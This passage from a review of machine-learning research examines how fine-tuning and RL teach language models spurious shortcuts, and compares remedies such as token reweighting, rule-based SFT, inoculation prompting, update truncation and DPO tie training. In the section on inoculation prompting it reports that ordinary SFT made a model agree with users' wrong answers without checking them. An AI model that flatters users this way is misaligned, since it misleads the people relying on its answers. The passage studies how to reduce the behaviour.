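These experiments suggest that SFT teaches a model whatever regularities the solutions contain, useful or not. Wang and colleagues showed that these regularities can be arbitrary by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the text for a late stage of pretraining, which uses the same next-token loss as SFT. When they made each reply begin with "Chicken", a model trained on the edited text solved 37.2% of MATH500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original text.

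Regularities can also come from how the solutions were written. A model that sees the answer while writing a solution tends to state it early and then argue towards it. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on such solutions stated the right answer in the first fifth of their reasoning 45% to 49% of the time, versus about 36% for models trained on solutions written without seeing the answer. The first group did this even on new problems where they couldn't see the answer, and were less accurate.

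RL with a reward for right answers can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes leads to wrong answers during training. If one attempt at Natalia's problem calculates 72 and another guesses a number from 1 to 5, the first gets a higher reward, and guessing becomes less likely. If both reach 72 and only one contains the word "number", they get the same reward, so the reward doesn't discourage using the word. Wrong steps that happen to end in the right answer also get full reward.

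The most direct evidence comes from outside arithmetic. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to rate image quality from 1 to 5. Each prompt included a preliminary rating of either 1.5 or 4.5. Before training, switching from the low rating to the high one raised the model's own rating of the same image by 0.82. After training with random preliminary ratings, this effect fell to 0.007. After training with preliminary ratings that matched the image's quality about 90% of the time, it grew to 1.37. GRPO removed or strengthened the shortcut depending on whether following the cue earned a reward.

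RL can even create a shortcut that barely lowers accuracy. For *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model on factual questions, which often needed a web search, and mathematics problems, which didn't. Only the factual questions carried a tag that looked like a web index number. When the researchers added the tag to GSM8K problems, the model's search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The model could search unnecessarily and still answer correctly, so rewarding correct answers did little to discourage needless searches.

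## What reduces reliance on shortcuts?

Researchers have tried RL, as well as the varied rules and written steps that worked well in the card game. They have also tried changing the loss, the content of the examples, the training prompt, the model's weights after training and the preference data.

Most of these methods raised accuracy, but only some of the experiments tested the models with the cue removed or reversed.

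### Changing the weight of each token

Ordinary SFT gives every token the same weight. In *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write SFT and three alternatives as a single loss:

loss = − Σ wₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The methods differ only in the weight wₜ:

- SFT: wₜ = 1
- focal loss: wₜ = (1 − pₜ)², which favours tokens the model finds hard
- DFT (dynamic fine-tuning): wₜ = pₜ, which favours tokens the model already finds likely
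- TrimSFT: wₜ = exp(−(Δₜ − 1.5)² / (2 × 0.8²)), which favours tokens in between

Here pₜ is the probability of the correct token, and Δₜ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of pₜ to the probability of the most likely incorrect token. A positive Δₜ means the model already gives the correct token the highest probability. Training treats the weights as constants, so it can't lower the loss by changing them.

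The table applies the formulas to three tokens of "48 + 24 = 72", with the same invented probabilities as before and invented rivals.

| Correct token | Probability | Strongest rival | SFT | Focal loss | DFT | TrimSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| = (easy) | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| + (middling) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 72 (hard) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

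Training raises the model's raw score for a correct token in proportion to wₜ(1 − pₜ). The token 72 receives 75% of the total push on these three tokens with SFT, 98% with focal loss, 47% with DFT and only 8% with TrimSFT. TrimSFT therefore trains the model very little on the result of the calculation when the model would get it wrong, and 91% of the push goes to the plus sign.

This seems an odd way to teach arithmetic, but it worked much better than SFT. Jia and colleagues trained six base models on 20,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and tested them on five benchmarks, most of them much harder than GSM8K. These are the average scores for two of the models:

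| Model | Before training (%) | SFT (%) | Focal loss (%) | DFT (%) | TrimSFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.63 | 15.47 | 3.27 | 29.30 | 31.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.18 | 4.34 | 1.29 | 7.21 | 7.84 |

TrimSFT had the best average on five of the six models, and DFT was slightly ahead on the sixth. In both rows of the table, DFT alone achieved more than four-fifths of TrimSFT's gain over SFT, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving less weight to hard tokens.

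A further test on the Qwen model supports this. Reducing the weight of only the hard tokens gave 66.0% on MATH500, and reducing the weight of only the easy tokens gave 28.8%, compared with 40.0% for SFT. Widening TrimSFT's band, which makes the weights more equal, lowered the average score towards SFT's.

Jia and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it isn't known whether TrimSFT reduces reliance on shortcuts. TrimSFT's weights depend on how confident the model is, whatever the reason for that confidence. Yu and colleagues raise a related problem in their survey, that probability or loss alone can't distinguish a hard reasoning step from a noisy token.

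The formula suggests that TrimSFT's effect would depend on the cue. If a planted word is very unlikely at first, TrimSFT gives it almost no weight, and the model might never learn to write it. A small digit that already has a reasonable probability under the model could get nearly full weight, so TrimSFT might do little to stop the model from learning a narrow answer range.

### Teaching when a rule applies

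Another approach keeps the SFT loss but changes the content of the training examples. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that worked solutions encourage a model to associate keywords with theorems without learning when the theorems apply.

Researchers asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applied to a triangle and varied the size of one angle, B. The expected answer was yes only when B was 90°, but the phrase "right angle" strongly influenced models even when B had another value. This may not always be a mistake, since the right angle could be at another corner, so the result depends on the exact wording of the question.

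A geometry problem with a circle, a diameter and a tangent gives clearer evidence. The models had to judge which of several angles were right angles, and they wrongly labeled some other angles as right angles, apparently because the problem mentioned a tangent. SFT on ordinary worked solutions made this worse.

The proposed remedy, Theorem-SFT, trains models on descriptions of rules instead of solutions to problems. Each description gives the conditions for using a rule, examples where it fails, and a way to match the rule's abstract roles, such as "base" and "height", to the objects in a problem. Peng and colleagues extracted about 6,400 rules from the MATH training set and also built examples that chain two to five rules together.

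The table compares the models before training, after ordinary SFT on MATH solutions and after Theorem-SFT. GSM1K is a set of basic arithmetic problems.

| Model | Test | Before (%) | SFT (%) | Theorem-SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM1K | 56.3 | 39.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM1K | 73.9 | 64.2 | 76.1 |
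| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM1K | 39.9 | 26.7 | 41.4 |

On MATH, the smallest model that Peng and colleagues trained with Theorem-SFT scored 8.8 points higher than the untrained model and 16 points higher than the same model trained with ordinary SFT. On arithmetic, Theorem-SFT added only 1 to 2 points, while ordinary SFT lowered scores by 10 to 17, so the main benefit of Theorem-SFT there was avoiding that loss.

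That damage is also relevant to the low SFT scores of Shuieh and colleagues. Llama-3.2-3B lost 17 points on arithmetic after SFT on solutions with no planted cue, at half their learning rate. Their gap of more than 20 points is much closer to this loss than to the 6-point loss that Nikolich and colleagues found. The comparison is still imperfect because the training solutions came from MATH, not an arithmetic dataset.

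Theorem-SFT may have protected arithmetic simply because it doesn't train a model to imitate anyone's solutions, so the model's own way of calculating may stay intact. Peng and colleagues report the keyword tests only for untrained models and models trained with ordinary SFT, so the evidence for Theorem-SFT is limited to accuracy results.

One of the paper's own examples shows why accuracy isn't enough, because the model's correct answer doesn't follow from its working. The model trained with Theorem-SFT had to solve (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³, and gave the correct roots 3, 5 and 7. But it expanded the right-hand side with 400x instead of 600x, which led to the expression x³ − 15x² + 37.67x − 105. It then factored this as (x − 5)(x² − 10x + 21), which would be correct only if the coefficient of x were 71.

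### Naming the cue in the training prompt

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep a model from learning an unwanted behaviour in its training examples. The researchers include an instruction to produce that behaviour in each training prompt, then leave it out when they use the model.

One of their experiments involves arithmetic. They trained Gemma 2B Instruct on 1,000 problems about greatest common divisors, in which the user always proposes the right answer. In one, the user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160 is 32. The training response praises the user's reasoning and then checks the answer:

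- 192 = 160 × 1 + 32
- 160 = 32 × 5 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 32, so the user is right. But the praise comes before the calculation, and praise is the right response to every training problem. A model can therefore learn to agree with the user without checking anything, even though all the arithmetic in the data is correct.

To test for this shortcut, Wichers and colleagues measured how often the model agreed with a wrong answer. They measured its ability separately, on problems where the user proposed no answer. Ordinary SFT made the model more likely to agree with wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct." to the training prompts reduced this, as did most similar instructions. The improvement carried over to other kinds of task. Most of these instructions also slightly lowered accuracy on greatest common divisor problems, but they raised it on a separate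 modular arithmetic task.

The method was sensitive to wording. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in that instruction made it much less effective. Asking the model to praise the user reduced the praise but generally not the agreement with wrong answers. The unrelated instruction "Answer in English." also worked poorly, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Warning the model only at test time that the user might be wrong helped little, even with the best of seven warnings.

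Wichers and colleagues explain the effect with a simple approximation:

change without the instruction = k × (rate in the training data − rate the instruction already produces)

The factor k is the share of the learned change that carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose the training responses always agree with the user, and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time. Ordinary training would raise that rate by 80 percentage points. If the instruction alone makes the model agree 90% of the time, training with the instruction would add only 10 points. The rate without the instruction would then rise by at most 10 points, provided k is no more than 1.

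The formula predicts that instructions which produce more of the behaviour before training protect better against it. Across the instructions tested for greatest common divisors, the correlation between the two was 0.57. Some instructions that produced plenty of agreement gave little protection, so this is only a rough guide to choosing an instruction.

They also planted a cue in a set of restaurant reviews. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test reversed this pattern. Stating the pattern in the training prompts recovered most of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B Instruct had lost by learning it. Naming food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse, so the method depends on identifying the cue correctly.

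Both experiments measured shortcut reliance directly, and the one with divisor problems measured it in arithmetic. However, preliminary results from two other tasks suggest the protection may weaken with longer training. Wichers and colleagues tested only SFT and left RL to future work.

### Cutting the fine-tuning update

A shortcut may come to light only after training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, try to remove it without retraining. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, which gives the update ΔW for each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition then splits the update into a sum of simple components, ordered from largest to smallest:

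ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ gives the size of a component, and the vectors u and v give its direction. Sun and Troitskii keep the largest components, drop the rest and add the result to the original weights. They suggest that the large components hold the widely useful patterns learned in fine-tuning, while the small ones hold weaker regularities, including shortcuts.

The truncation experiments covered three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four classification tasks, including natural language inference and toxic comment detection. The measure of shortcut reliance was the difference in accuracy between examples that fit the spurious pattern and examples that don't. In all 12 combinations of model and task, truncation reduced this gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to fivefold, but a 68% reduction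 is only about threefold.

Keeping the smallest components or a random selection gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap than keeping the largest. Training with LoRA, which limits the update to a small number of components from the start, didn't reproduce the benefit.

Truncation doesn't use labels, but Sun and Troitskii used them to choose how much to cut. They tried several cuts for each combination and reported the one that reduced the gap most within the 2-point limit. To measure the gap, they needed test examples sorted by whether they fit the shortcut, so someone who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't choose the cut this way. Reporting the best of several cuts also probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would be on new data.

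Truncation might also work by partly undoing the fine-tuning. The best cuts kept only 5% to 20% of the components, although keeping 90% of the update's energy (the sum of the squared σ values) requires about three-quarters of them. In an extreme test, Sun and Troitskii put a marker before every negative film review in the training set. The fine-tuned model scored 51% when the marker no longer predicted the rating. Cutting the update to 5% of its components raised this to 87%, close to the original model's 88%. Sun and Troitskii accept that truncation reversed the fine-tuning here, and that partial reversal may contribute to their other results.

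The SFT models of Shuieh and colleagues probably scored well below their starting points, so moving their weights back towards the original weights should raise their scores whether or not they had learned a shortcut. That would make a test on arithmetic hard to interpret. The test would need problems on which the planted cue gives a wrong answer.

### Adding ties to preference data

Preference-based training can also teach a model to use spurious features. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO for a model that scores responses by adding up weighted features. They prove that the model generally gives some weight to a spurious feature if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with a real sign of quality and receives some of the credit for that quality.

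As with annotation artifacts, more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. The proof assumes that the differences in score stay small, but a small neural network showed the same pattern. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25% no matter how many ordinary preference pairs they trained it on. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) makes a similar argument about DPO in recommendation systems.

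Moya and colleagues try to reduce reliance on shortcuts by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features. They choose the "preferred" response in each tie at random and leave the DPO loss unchanged.

Random labels may seem to teach nothing, but DPO penalises a confident mistake more than it rewards a confident success. If m is the difference between the model's scores for the two responses, the average loss over both possible labels is

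−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

When the model has no preference, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If a spurious feature gives one response a lead of 2, the loss is 0.13 when the random label agrees with the model and 2.13 when it disagrees, for an average of 1.13. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model has no preference. Since the responses differ only in spurious features, the model can reach this point by giving those features less weight, and training on the pair doesn't push it to change the weight of the real ones.

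The experiment with a language model used invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped determine which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees did not, but they correlated with quality in the training data.

| Test data | Ordinary DPO (%) | DPO with ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.25 | 92.40 |
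| Correlation suppressed | 74.00 | 82.85 |
| Correlation reversed | 64.20 | 86.70 |

Ordinary DPO lost 28 points when the correlation was reversed, and training with ties recovered most of that loss, which is direct evidence that the model relied less on the shortcut. Oddly, the model trained with ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was suppressed. Either the reversed test was easier or the ties had made the model slightly biased against the irrelevant details.

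The extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement, because adding the same number of ties with little contrast in their spurious features gave only 77% on the reversed test.

The hotel results differ from the steady DPO scores of Shuieh and colleagues partly because following the cue means choosing the wrong hotel, whereas a planted word doesn't necessarily cause a calculation error. The hotel experiment has no SFT model for comparison, so it can't show which method is more prone to shortcuts.

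Ties add to the compute needed for training, and many of them have little effect. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, first train a model on the ordinary preferences and then choose the ties on which its two scores differ most, since a pair it already scores equally needs no correction. On a version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. Even 300 chosen ties did better than 750 random ones. The method needs fewer ties but requires an extra training run to score them.

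*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) replaces the random labels with labels that always oppose the style favoured in the ordinary data. With the right weights, the average style differences in the ordinary and opposing data cancel out. Unlike random labelling, this method requires knowing the direction of the spurious correlation.

### What each method needs to know

The methods differ most in how much someone has to know about the shortcut beforehand.

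| Method | Knowledge of the shortcut | Main extra cost | Was shortcut reliance measured after the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrimSFT | none | almost none | no, only accuracy |
| Theorem-SFT | none about the particular cue | writing thousands of rule descriptions | no, only accuracy |
| Inoculation prompting | the cue, described in words | testing several instructions | yes, including in arithmetic |
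| Truncation | labelled groups, to choose the cut as in the experiment | decomposing the weight matrices | yes, in classification |
| Tie training | how to vary the cue without changing quality | building and training on extra pairs | yes, in hotel choices |

Tie training can in principle work on cues that nobody has identified, as long as the paired responses differ in them. But reliable ties are hard to build. In both hotel experiments, the researchers knew which details were irrelevant because they had designed the data.

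Arithmetic has an advantage here because a program can check whether two solutions reach the right answer. For Natalia's problem, one could pair a correct solution containing "number" with a copy that omits the word. To cover unknown cues, one could pair correct solutions by different writers, although one might still explain the steps better.

Ties wouldn't help with a narrow answer range. Two different answers to the same question can't both be right, so no tie can separate the size of an answer from its correctness. The direct remedy is to add training problems with larger answers. Another option could be an inoculation prompt, used during training, with a statement that the answer lies between 1 and 5, but none of these experiments tested that.
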